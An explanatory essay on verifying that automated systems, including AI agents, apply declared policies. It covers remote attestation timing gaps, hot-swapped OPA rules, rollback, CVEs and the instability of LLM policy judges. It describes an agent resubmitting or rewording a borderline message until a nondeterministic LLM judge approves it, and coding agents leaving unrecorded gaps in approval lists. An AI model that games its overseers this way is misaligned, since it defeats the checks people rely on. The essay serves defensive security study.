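Hossen proposes hashing every file that the run is set up to read, then running from the same copy that the checker verified. In these projects, such an approval would have lapsed at about one change in ten. Tying approval to a snapshot of the whole repository would be simpler, but a change to any file would end it. Listing the files is harder. In 59 of 62 runs, two AI coding agents asked to produce the list included every file that Hossen had identified. In two of the other three runs, they left out all the files that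 defined the deployment, and the resulting record did not show the omission. Hossen therefore recommends using the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, or a list that the project declares in advance.

### A change that somebody undoes before the next inspection

None of this helps with the administrator who added a second domain to the running engine from noon to three on Tuesday, because a last-moment check during those hours would have compared each message with the wrong rules.

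*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) solves a version of this problem for very small computers, such as the chip in an electricity meter. Remote attestation lets a distant verifier judge what a device is running. The verifier sends a challenge, a value it has not used before, and the device returns a keyed hash of the challenge and its program memory. Only a holder of the device's secret key can compute that hash, so a correct answer shows what the memory contained at that moment. But a meter could run altered software all month and restore the approved version when the challenge arrives.

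Their paper defines security against this trick as a game between a verifier and an adversary:

1. The verifier chooses a time *t0*, the start of the period it cares about.
2. The adversary takes full control of the device's software and may run the attestation routine as often as it likes.
3. At a later time *t_att*, the adversary receives a challenge.
4. The adversary wins if the verifier accepts its answer as proof of the expected memory contents *M*, although the memory differed from *M* at some moment between *t0* and *t_att*.

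A scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of making a change that goes undetected. Periodic checks don't meet this definition, because the adversary can make a change after one check and undo it before the next. Checking more often takes up much of the processor's time. On a typical chip running at 8 MHz, hashing 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. If the quickest harmful change, including undoing it, takes a million cycles, the gap between checks must be shorter than that. This leaves less than 1 / (1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of the processor's time for the device's real work. Random timing doesn't help, because the longest possible gap must still be shorter than the quickest change.

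Their design, called RATA, adds a small circuit that watches every write to program memory. In the version for devices with a clock, the circuit stores the time of the latest write in a protected location. Software can read this location, but any attempt to write to it resets the device. The location also lies inside the memory that the keyed hash covers. The verifier accepts a report only if it passes two tests:

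```
t_LMT < t0                      the last write came before the period began
H = HMAC(key(challenge), M)     the memory, including t_LMT, is as expected
```

Here *t_LMT* is the reported time of the last modification, and HMAC is a standard keyed hash. An adversary who reports the true time fails the upper test, and one who reports an earlier time fails the lower test because the hash covers the true time.

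If the mail gateway worked this way, a verifier on Wednesday could set *t0* to Monday at nine. The stored time would be Tuesday at three, when the administrator removed the extra domain, and the report would fail even though the rules were correct again. The verifier could not tell from the stored time what had changed. An authorised update on Tuesday at four would overwrite the stored time, so a verifier who wanted to cover the whole week would need a report from just before each update.

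Many cheap devices have no trustworthy clock. For these, RATA stores a challenge instead of a time. If anything has written to program memory since the last report, the circuit copies the next challenge into the protected location; otherwise the old one stays. For example, the verifier might send challenge 41 on Monday, just after the device starts, and challenge 42 on Wednesday. If Wednesday's report still contains 41, the memory has not changed since Monday's report. If it contains 42, the memory has changed, but the report does not show when. In this version, the device must confirm that each challenge comes from the real verifier, and the verifier must never reuse one, because otherwise an adversary could put an old challenge back.

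RATA adds little hardware. Together with the attestation circuit it builds on, the version with a clock adds 1.4% to both the processor's logic elements and its registers. The version without a clock adds 3.8% and 4.8% respectively. RATA can also save time, because a device whose memory has not changed needs to hash only the 32-byte record, which takes about a tenth as long as hashing 4 kilobytes.

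The security proof shows that anyone who could win the game against RATA could also forge a report in the underlying attestation system. The researchers had earlier proved that system secure, assuming nobody can forge the keyed hash. They used an automated checker to confirm that the circuit follows its specification. The proof also assumes that the processor behaves as documented and never runs code from data memory, and that the adversary cannot tamper with the hardware or physically extract its key.

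RATA watches only program memory. A policy engine usually loads its rules as data, so the design would protect the engine but miss a changed rule, unless the engineers also placed the rules in the watched region. RATA also suits chips with about 64 kilobytes of memory that run one program for months. A server that runs an AI model rewrites its memory constantly, so the time of the last write would not be informative. Servers instead use registers in a separate security chip to record what the machine loads.

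### A new report about old facts

The challenge in an attestation is an example of a nonce, a value that a verifier uses once. Without it, a device could record an honest report on Monday and send the same one on Wednesday. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the body that sets internet standards, describes three ways to establish freshness, meaning that a report is recent enough to rely on:

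- With a timestamp, the machine signs the time along with the report. The verifier has to trust the machine's clock, and many hardware-protected environments have no clock of their own.
- With a nonce, the verifier sends an unpredictable value and the machine signs it into the report. The signature must then be newer than the nonce. The verifier needs no shared clock, but it has to make an extra exchange and remember each nonce.
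- With an epoch identifier, a separate service regularly broadcasts a new value, and every machine includes the latest one in its reports. This suits large numbers of machines, though an attacker who delays the broadcasts can make an old report look current.

With all three, the machine may change immediately after the report is signed. The verifier can only decide how old a report it will accept.

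A nonce also leaves the time before the report open. It shows when the machine signed, but the machine may have collected the facts much earlier. For example, a server may measure its software when it starts, store the values, and sign them with a new nonce three weeks later. If the verifier trusts the machine to state how old the values are, it can add that age to the time since it sent the nonce:

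```
(time since nonce sent) + (stated age of the value) < limit
```

If a measured value can be at most one hour old, a report containing a three-week-old value would fail even if it arrived two seconds after the nonce. Even a value that the machine measured a second ago describes only that second. A nonce sent on Wednesday would have proved that the gateway's report was new and its rules were correct then, but not that the rules were correct on Tuesday afternoon. RATA covers the earlier period because its circuit was monitoring throughout.

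### Ways to close the gap and what they cost

When one program controls both the check and the use, it can combine them. The gateway could look up the address, consult the engine and send the message in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. That operation must be quick, so a person would have no time to read the contract during it. When another party controls the object, as with a web page, the program can at best check again just before acting. It then has to stop if anything relevant has changed, which could happen often on a busy page.

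A delay between checking and use is acceptable if the system uses the same object that was checked. For example, if the gateway keeps the address and the exact attachment, the approver can take half an hour to review the contract. But the object may be out of date by the time the system uses it, so facts that can change, such as whether Priya still works there, need another check.

A lock prevents changes until the action is complete. The company could stop edits to the address book while a message waits, or stop rule changes while the agent is working. Everyone else then has to wait, including an engineer with an urgent security fix, and a program that crashes while holding a lock can block the others indefinitely. Likewise, to keep its memory from changing during attestation, a small device does nothing else while it computes the hash, and a half-second pause may be too long if the device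 controls machinery. Locking is even harder across many servers, because they rarely change their rules at the same instant.

Recording every change doesn't interrupt anyone, but it doesn't prevent the changes either. By the time anyone reads the record, the contract has gone to the consultancy. However, a record can give an outsider evidence about a whole period, whereas a single correct result doesn't show whether the operator combined the steps or held the lock all week. For that evidence to be reliable, the recorder must be beyond the operator's control. RATA protects it only against software attacks. The proof doesn't cover physical tampering, and an operator who keeps the device in its own building can open the case.

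## What happens when rules are replaced while the system is running?

The administrator who added a domain to the running engine on Tuesday did not publish the change. Organisations also replace rules in running systems openly, which engineers call a hot swap. They may need to block a newly discovered attack, correct a mistake in the rules, or remove the permissions of somebody who has left. The old rules can do harm until they are replaced, and restarting every server takes time and interrupts the service. Even an authorised swap complicates the proof, because "the declared policy" then refers to different files at different times.

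### How Open Policy Agent loads new rules

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that can load new rules while it answers requests. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a page of the project's documentation, describes the process:

1. The publisher packs the rules and the data they use into a compressed archive called a bundle. The bundle can include a revision, a label that identifies this version.
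2. The publisher adds a signed list of the files in the bundle, with a hash of each.
3. Each server running OPA regularly asks the publishing server for a new bundle. In the documentation's example, it waits 10 to 20 seconds between requests. With an alternative called long polling, the publishing server holds the request open and replies as soon as it has an update.
4. OPA checks the signature with a public key that the operator installed separately. It also checks that the bundle contains exactly the listed files and that every hash matches.
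5. If all the checks succeed, OPA activates the bundle and applies the new rules immediately. Otherwise it keeps the old bundle and reports the failure.

An auditor repeating the hash check needs to compute the hashes the way OPA does. OPA hashes rule files byte for byte, but it converts JSON and YAML data files to a standard form before hashing them, so extra spaces don't change the result. Hashing the raw bytes of a data file may therefore give a different hash from the one in the signed list.

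The signature check also doesn't cover delta bundles, the small data patches that OPA accepts, because they cannot be signed. If the email rule reads its approved domains from a data file, an operator who uses delta bundles to update that list faster loses the signature check on it.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can log each decision with its input, result and time. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, each entry also gives the revision of the bundle in use. The publisher chooses the revision label, so two different bundles could have the same one unless the publisher uses something like the policy hash. The log can also have gaps, because operators can write rules that exclude chosen decisions, and OPA drops entries that exceed a configured rate. Operators write these exclusions in OPA's policy language, so a change of rules can also change what the log records.

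### Three servers and one new rule

Suppose that the email service now has three servers, each deciding 50 requests a second. At noon the organisation publishes a rule that removes a former partner's domain from the approved list, and the publishing server immediately shows the new hash. The three servers load the rule 10, 35 and 60 seconds later. Until then, each keeps applying the old one:

```
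server 1:   50 × 10 =   500
server 2:   50 × 35 = 1,750
server 3:   50 × 60 = 3,000
total                 5,250 decisions under the old rule
```

That is more than half of the 9,000 decisions the servers make in that minute. For most of the minute, the servers also differ in which messages they allow, so an agent that retries a refused message may reach a server that still allows it.

Whether these decisions broke the declared policy depends on when the new version took effect. If it applied from the moment of publication, all 5,250 decisions that the new rule would have decided differently were violations. If the organisation had declared that servers have 60 seconds to update, none were. With a limit of 30 seconds, the second server was 5 seconds late and the third was 30 seconds late, so 1,750 of the decisions were violations.

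The claim to be proved therefore needs a version number. Let *v* be the version used for a decision and *V(t)* the set of versions that the organisation permits at time *t*. Then:

```
A(x, t) = P_v(x, s(t))    the action followed version v
v is in V(t)              version v was permitted at that time
```

The time of a decision is not enough to identify *v*. Forty seconds after noon, two servers were using the new rule and one was still using the old one, so a log entry that gives only the time could refer to either rule. A proof therefore has to name the version used for each decision, ideally in a signed receipt. Status reports can help an operator find servers that are slow to update. According to OPA's programming reference, *package bundle*, these reports include the active revision and the time of the last successful activation.

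Cloud providers document much longer delays for changes to their customers' permissions. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of 2 minutes for an edit to an access policy, and potentially 7 minutes or longer. Group membership changes typically take several minutes but can take hours. Removing somebody from a group is generally slower than adding them, although a late removal is usually more dangerous than a late addition. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* gives up to 10 minutes for most role changes, and several hours for some accounts that programs use. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* gives no figure for Amazon's access-control service, but *Amazon KMS eventual consistency* gives a few seconds at most in typical cases, and several minutes in some, for its key-management service.

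An inspection can also show outdated rules when enforcement is up to date. Microsoft describes a command that may keep listing a role for about 10 minutes after Azure has deleted it, because the command reads from a cache.

### Old permissions and new documents

A delay can also give someone access to material added after their permission was removed. Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube use a shared system called Zanzibar to store and check permissions. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If a server checks Bob's next request against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new material.

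Applying two permission changes out of order can cause the same problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it, where they inherit the folder's permissions. A server that has applied Charlie's change but not Alice's will show Bob the documents.

Always using the newest permissions would prevent both errors, but servers would have to wait for messages from distant data centres. Zanzibar handles more than 10 million requests a second and answers most permission checks within about 10 milliseconds, which leaves no time for that. It uses a consistency token instead, which its designers call a zookie. When Charlie saves his changes, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may, and Zanzibar returns a token containing the current time. The application stores the token with the document and sends it along whenever somebody asks to read that version.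 Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the token:

```
time of Bob's removal < time in token ≤ time of permissions used
```

The check therefore accounts for Bob's removal. This works because Google's Spanner database gives changes timestamps that preserve the order of cause and effect, even across data centres.

The token sets only a minimum for how recent the permissions must be. If Alice removes Bob after Charlie's last edit, Bob may briefly still be able to read what he could before. Applications also have to store and send the tokens, and without one Zanzibar uses reasonably recent permissions, which may be too old. The email service could borrow the idea by storing the current rule version with each document and refusing to send the document under any earlier version. A price list written this afternoon could then not go to a partner whose domain the organisation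 removed this morning.

Zanzibar also had to prevent a single decision from mixing two versions of the rules, since several servers may work on one request. Suppose that the rule requiring a manager's approval for contracts is in the attachments file in version 1 and moves to the recipients file in version 2. A decision that combines the recipients file from version 1 with the attachments file from version 2 requires no approval, although both versions require it.

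Zanzibar avoids this by choosing one configuration time for each request, from a range available to every server in the cluster. If the three email servers worked this way, they would all keep the old rule until the slowest had received the new one. They would never disagree, but they would decide 9,000 requests under the old rule instead of 5,250.

### An old policy with a valid signature

A signature shows who approved a file, and remains valid after a newer file replaces the one signed. An attacker who controls the publishing server but not the signing key could therefore send out last year's rules, which allowed mail to any address. OPA's documented checks would not stop this rollback. A bundle's signature can include the time of signing, but OPA does not use that time in verification.

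One defence is a version counter, in which each policy contains a number and the engine rejects any policy numbered lower than the highest it has accepted. The engine has to store that highest number where an attacker can't reset it, and a newly installed server has no earlier number to compare against. To return to old rules after a faulty update, the organisation must publish them again under a new number.

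An expiry date works even on a new server, provided its clock is right. An attacker can still use an old policy until it expires, so short validity periods are safer. But the publisher must then sign the rules more often, and a long outage of the signing system would leave every server without a valid policy.

Another defence is a revocation epoch, a central number that the organisation raises to cancel everything it approved earlier. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, combine epochs with expiry and version checks in a design for AI agents that change cloud infrastructure. An approval service signs a certificate for one action. The agent has no credentials of its own for making changes, so it must present the certificate to a broker. Besides checking that the request matches the certificate and that nobody has used the certificate before, the broker requires that:

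```
the current time is within the certificate's validity period
certificate's policy version   = active policy version
certificate's revocation epoch = active revocation epoch
```

Raising the epoch by one cancels every outstanding approval, including harmless ones, so the agents have to apply again. In return, the broker needs only the current epoch number instead of a list of revoked certificates.

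He and Yu's prototype gets the active values from a revocation service every 5 seconds. After they raised the epoch, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start rejecting all the old certificates. Most of that delay comes from storing the values between requests. Reading a stored value takes 0.03 milliseconds, while querying the service takes 2.4. Since the broker already adds 28 milliseconds to a typical change on one platform and 137 on another, querying the service before each rare, high-risk action would add little delay. With thousands of brokers, though, the load on the service could become a problem.

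The broker rejected all 1,000 test cases in each of nine scenarios, including outdated policy versions and epochs. These tests cover conditions that He and Yu built the broker to check, so they are better evidence that the code works than that the design is complete. The design also relies on the revocation service, so anyone who could set the active version back to last year's could make the broker treat that policy as current. Raising the epoch does not revoke credentials that the broker has already obtained. AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, although the broker limits what each one can do.

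### When the new rules do not load

If the broker loses contact with the revocation service, its stored values expire after 5 seconds and it rejects every request. This is called failing closed, as opposed to failing open, which lets every request through. When a new bundle is invalid, OPA instead continues with the old rules. If the operator has enabled saving bundles to disk, OPA can also load the last active bundle after a restart when it can't reach the publishing server.

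Keeping the old rules is sensible after a failed routine update, but not if the update was meant to stop an attack in progress. An attacker who can block downloads can keep the old rules in force indefinitely, unless the rules expire.

For the email agent, failing closed is usually the better choice, since most messages can wait and nobody can recall a leaked contract. The choice is harder when a refusal can itself do serious harm. Failing closed also turns a fault in the policy system into an outage of everything that depends on it, and He and Yu acknowledge that their broker is a single point of failure. Their emergency route lets authorised people sign an override, which raises an alert and is permanently recorded, but their security proof does not cover that route.

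How a rule is written can determine whether it fails by denying everything or by allowing everything. In OPA, a delta bundle with an empty list of changes deletes all the data in memory. If the email rule takes its approved domains from that data, it will then deny every message. A rule that allowed every domain except those on a blocked list would allow every message after the same update.

### Valid rules that crashed the interpreter

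A new rule set can also pass its checks and then crash the program that reads it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its Falcon sensor, a program that looks for attacks on customers' computers, and Windows machines that received them crashed. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company sends such rules as data, which an interpreter in the running sensor reads. This lets the company respond to new threats without changing the sensor's code.

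In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Testing missed the mismatch because the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matched any value, so the interpreter never needed to read that field. The first rules that customers received had the same wildcard. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a specific value instead. The validator, a program that checks rules before release, approved the rule because it used the definition's count of 21 inputs. The interpreter then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed the machine.

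A signature or hash would not have helped, because the file was the one CrowdStrike meant to send. Certification had not covered it either, because CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through Microsoft's tests with the newest rule files available at the time, and these rules came later. The company stresses that such content is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver", which is true of its format, but the data still determined what the code in the kernel did.

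CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and stopped the interpreter from reading past the end of the list. It now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and it added tests that put a specific value in each field. New rules now go to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, with time to watch for problems before each expansion. Customers can choose when and where to install them.

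Google had a similar failure eleven months later, on 12 June 2025. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had released new code for its policy checker region by region, but no policy used the faulty part during that rollout. A policy change with unintended blank fields then reached every region within seconds, and the checker crashed worldwide. In ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google says it would have caught the fault in staging had it used a feature flag, a switch for turning on a feature gradually. According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, engineers had identified the cause within 10 minutes and were preparing an emergency bypass.

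Releasing both rules and code in stages limits this kind of damage, but it means deliberately keeping two versions in force, perhaps for much longer than the minute in the email example. If customers also choose when to update, the publisher's release date is weak evidence of which rules a particular machine applied.

### Hot swaps or frozen rules

The alternative is to freeze the rules, so that a system loads them when it starts and can change them only by restarting. This simplifies verification, because one file should account for every decision between two restarts. The advantage would be smaller over a system whose kernel measures each reload. Freezing also gives people time to test a change. AWS similarly advises customers to change permissions in a separate setup routine that runs infrequently, and to confirm that the changes have spread before other work depends on them.

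The drawback is that a known mistake stays in force for longer. If the organisation needed 10 minutes to restart the three email servers, and they kept applying the old rule until then, they would make 90,000 decisions under it instead of 5,250. If they restarted one at a time, some would also apply the new rule while others still applied the old one.

Hot swaps are easiest to justify when they withdraw a permission or block an attack, because every minute of delay may do harm. Delaying a new permission is often only an inconvenience. An organisation could therefore allow immediate swaps that make the rules stricter and require a review and a restart for any that loosen them. This is easy to enforce for a list of approved domains, because a program can check that every domain on the new list was already on the old one. Comparing two sets of complex rules is much harder. A stricter rule can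 also do damage, as when a CrowdStrike rule meant to detect attacks crashed customers' computers.

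## How can the right rules be applied wrongly?

Rules have no effect until a program applies them, and two programs can apply the same file differently. Suppose the company that runs the email agent replaces its domain rule with a list of approved addresses. During an investigation it wants to stop all outgoing mail, so it empties the list and publishes the hash of the new file:

```
send_email:
    allowed_addresses: []
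```

Version 1 of the policy engine looks for the recipient in the list, finds nobody there and refuses every message. Version 2 adds a convenience for teams that want no restriction, which can now leave the list out. The programmer detects a missing list with a test that, in Python and some other languages, also succeeds when the list is present but empty:

```
version 1:   allow if recipient in allowed_addresses
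version 2:   allow if (not allowed_addresses) or (recipient in allowed_addresses)
```

After the upgrade, the agent can send messages to anyone. The hash still matches, and the log accurately records that the engine approved each message. The rules in memory, *R(t)*, still equal the committed file, *B*, but the engine's decision, *I(B, x, s)*, no longer equals the decision the company intended, *P(x, s)*.

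### Attested rules in Kata Containers

Such faults are easiest to study where a customer can already check which rules a machine received. Kata Containers is open-source software that runs applications inside small virtual machines. Its confidential version assumes that the operator of the physical machine (the host) may be hostile, so it uses hardware to isolate the virtual machine (the guest) from the host. The host still has to send the guest requests, such as to start a program or accept a file. A program inside the guest, the Kata agent, receives these requests and should check each one against a policy written in OPA's language. Customers can use attestation to confirm which policy the guest has.

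Between September 2025 and August 2026, the project disclosed four faults that undermined this arrangement. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

In one case the agent never consulted the policy. OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that a memory-management feature called mem-agent introduced two calls without the required check. A hostile host could use them to interfere with the guest's memory and slow the application down, but not to read the memory or run code. The feature is off by default. Even a policy that denied everything could not have blocked these calls. The agent's code for copying files has its own line that calls the policy check. If every operation needs such a line, a programmer who adds an operation can forget it. That mistake is harder to make if all incoming calls pass through one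 shared check.

A program can also consult the engine and misinterpret the reply. In OPA's language, a rule whose conditions are not met produces no value at all, unless its author has set a default. Suppose the email rule depends on the recipient's department, and a new contact has none on file. The result is then undefined, and the outcome depends on how somebody wrote the gateway:

```
gateway A:   refuse if the answer is "deny", otherwise send
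gateway B:   send if the answer is "allow", otherwise refuse
```

Gateway A sends the message and gateway B refuses it, with the same rules and the same engine.

### Checking one name and using another

The engine may also check one form of a name while the system acts on another. OPA's plugin for Envoy, a program that forwards web requests to servers, had this fault. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26205*, the plugin wrongly parsed some request paths as complete web addresses and dropped their first part, so the engine checked a different path from the one the server used. OSV's *GHSA-9f29-v6mm-pw6w* (2026) rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. The plugin and the server interpreted the same text differently from the start, whereas in a TOCTOU gap something changes between the check and the use.

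Kata's file-copying rule had a related weakness. It limited where the host could place files in the guest, but checked only the destination path. The host could send a symbolic link, which redirects to another location, and the rule did not check where the link led. OSV's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) reports that an untrusted host could write anywhere in the guest's workload image, overwrite programs and extract data. Contrast, another confidential computing tool, generated policies with the same weakness, and GitLab's advisory database describes the result as effectively "a full guest takeover".

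*CVE-2026-41326* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the patch, which restricts where links may be and where they may point. The patch changes both the rules and the agent, and the code shows that neither change works alone. The new agent also gives the engine the type of file and the target of any link. The old rules would ignore this information and still allow the dangerous links on the new agent. The new rules would refuse every copy on the old agent, because they check for a file type that it doesn't supply. The same policy file, with the same hash, therefore blocks all copying under the old agent and permits safe copying under the new one.

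### Failed steps and generated rules

The fault most damaging to attestation came from an ignored error. When a Kata guest starts, the host gives it a package of configuration data, including the policy, and the guest should verify the package before using it. OSV's *CVE-2025-58354* (2025) explains that on machines with Intel's TDX isolation, a host could make some reads fail, and the guest would ignore the error and skip the verification. The host could then run software of its choice while the guest attested as a harmless workload. The customer would see the expected values even though the guest had never checked its configuration against them.

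Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions in Kata Containers* (2026) traces the fault to how the agent handled read errors while checking whether its attestation program was present. Guests that keep this program in their initial memory image were not affected. Because the program may be left out deliberately, the patch described in SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58354* distinguishes between kinds of read error and halts the guest if its data is corrupt.

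The remaining fault was in the rules themselves. Genpolicy, a tool that can generate Kata policies, produced rules for attaching storage that were too weak. MITRE's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026) reports that a hostile host operator could place chosen content over sensitive locations, which might expose confidential information or make the guest accept an attacker's input. The agent could apply these rules exactly as written and still allow what the customer had meant to forbid. Fixing the tool does not fix the policies it has already generated, so customers have to regenerate them and publish new hashes.

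| Fault | Affected Kata versions | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-58354: guest skips a failed check | up to 3.20.0 | 6.9, medium | 3.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-41326: file-copy rule ignores links | 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 | 8.2, high | 3.29.0 |
| CVE-2026-64676: two calls without a policy check | before 4.0.0 | 5.7, medium | 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-77176: generated storage rules too weak | no full range published | 8.1, high | 4.1.0 |

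For the last of these, OSV's *CVE-2026-77176 affecting package kata-containers 3.32.0.kata0-2* (2026) lists Microsoft's package of version 3.32.0 as affected. Huber (2026) announced the fix on the project's behalf in *CVE-2026-77176*. The file-copy fault also affects the related Confidential Containers software from version 0.9.0 until 0.20.0, according to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database.

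Severity scores are a poor guide to how far a fault undermines the evidence. The skipped verification let a guest pass attestation as something it was not, yet *CVE-2025-58354* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), scores it 6.9, and Cybersecurity Help rates it low. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) gives 5.7 to the unchecked memory calls, which could only degrade performance.

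The engine can also be faulty. Styra's *CVE-2025-46569* describes a flaw in OPA before version 1.4.0 that let text from a request's path enter the query OPA evaluated. The catalogue *open-policy-agent* lists another flaw under February 2022, titled "Array literal misordering". An array's order matters if, for example, a rule compares the parts of a file path.

### Policies written in prose

An organisation can also give its policy to a language model as ordinary text. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models (anyone can download their trained parameters) that label content according to a written policy. The email company could supply the sentence "The agent may send email only to addresses at example.org", and no programmer would have to translate it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects, developers with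 too few examples to train a conventional classifier, and cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

Customers can read the text that the organisation hashed, which is an advantage over code, but the model has to interpret it again for every decision. It might count blind-copy recipients for one message and not for another, whereas a programmer would settle that question once.

The model's input also includes more than the policy. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a wrapper that passes the policy to the model and appends a short instruction about the form of the answer. Another wrapper might add different words. Operators also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which affects how long the model reasons.

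OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once. The larger model labelled 46.3% of inputs correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. An input counted as correct only if the model got every policy right, so accuracy on a single policy would be higher. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning may contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it received, so an explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. To save time, OpenAI also uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version assesses, so the written policy is applied only to the content they select.

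### Why the same model gives different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next word, but its answers can still vary because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. Such a small difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

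*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, as the most common reason a model gives different outputs for the same input. The verdict on one email can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at temperature zero, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text across different random seeds for only 17.6% of prompts. Verdicts vary much less than this, because many differently worded answers contain the same decision. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may also replace a model without changing its name.

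Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often verdicts change and separated chance from wording. They gave models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They ran each case three times at temperature zero, then rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators agreed had not altered its meaning. The effect of the wording is the difference between two rates:

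```
excess flips = (share of verdicts that differ after the rewrite)
             − (share that differ when the same text is run again)
```

For the four small models in the main test, between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts differed even when nothing had changed. Moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front of the policy raised that share by up to 9.1 percentage points. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts. An organisation that adds a version label to show auditors which policy was in force may therefore change some of the verdicts.

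The policy did affect the models' verdicts. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes when the policy was reworded without altering its meaning, but 6.3% of its verdicts still differed between identical runs. Greater capability seems to have reduced the effect of wording but not random variation. These rates probably overstate the variation in ordinary use, because half the cases from the main benchmark were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% of the benchmark as a whole.

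The choice of model mattered more. Pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of the same cases, so replacing one model with another would change at least 12% of verdicts.

A model's verdicts tend to vary most on close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a model compare pairs of chatbot answers, a task unrelated to safety, ten times each at temperature zero. It was unanimous on 40 of the 50 pairs, and on the other 10 about a third of its verdicts conflicted from run to run. When verdicts vary, retrying raises an agent's chance of approval. If a model allows a borderline email in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent, an agent that submits it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of at least one approval. The gateway could store and reuse its first verdict, but the agent could then reword the message.

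### Whether the written rules determine the verdict

A consistent model may still be following something other than the policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting the rule that a conversation had broken. The remaining policy allowed the conversation, so the verdict should have changed to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply custom policies, made that change in only 36% of cases and otherwise kept enforcing the deleted rule. A general model half its size made the change in 82% of cases when it could reason first. Reordering the rules also changed verdicts, with average consistency between 65.7% and 89.1% across four models. *LPG* was introducing a competing system, which may have influenced the comparison. It also tested only small models, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones.

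Longer policies with exceptions are harder still. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, asked models to identify every rule that a conversation broke, at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the share of cases in which they found exactly the right set:

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Rules built on invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
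| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact match is a strict standard, since the average conversation broke about six rules and a model that found five of them would still block the conversation. The rise from 2.0% to 42.3% is more relevant to a policy hash because the model and the rules stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues achieved it by presenting the rules one at a time and organising the relevant context beforehand. On the hardest policies, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest also added 14.5 points on a more lenient measure.

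In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same whether it received brief labels or the detailed policy. On a random sample, the best model also did much better than Bluesky's own moderation, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed posts and false alarms) of 0.60 against 0.22.

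High stability is easy to achieve when most posts are harmless, though. People judged only 2.7% of the random sample unsafe, and detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged. If a model flags 60 posts in 1,000 under a brief policy and 30 of those under a detailed one, 97% of its decisions are unchanged, but half of the posts it flagged are now allowed. Two of the models never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules in their explanations, although some of those rules may not have applied to any post.

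The written policy has little influence on some specialised classifiers. Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, the full Bluesky policy, and it still performed far worse than the general model it was built from. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied how eight systems judged slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Only systems that received their policy in the prompt responded to new definitions, and their explanations changed more than their decisions. A company could publish a new definition, hash it correctly and supply it to such a model, which would still block much the same posts.

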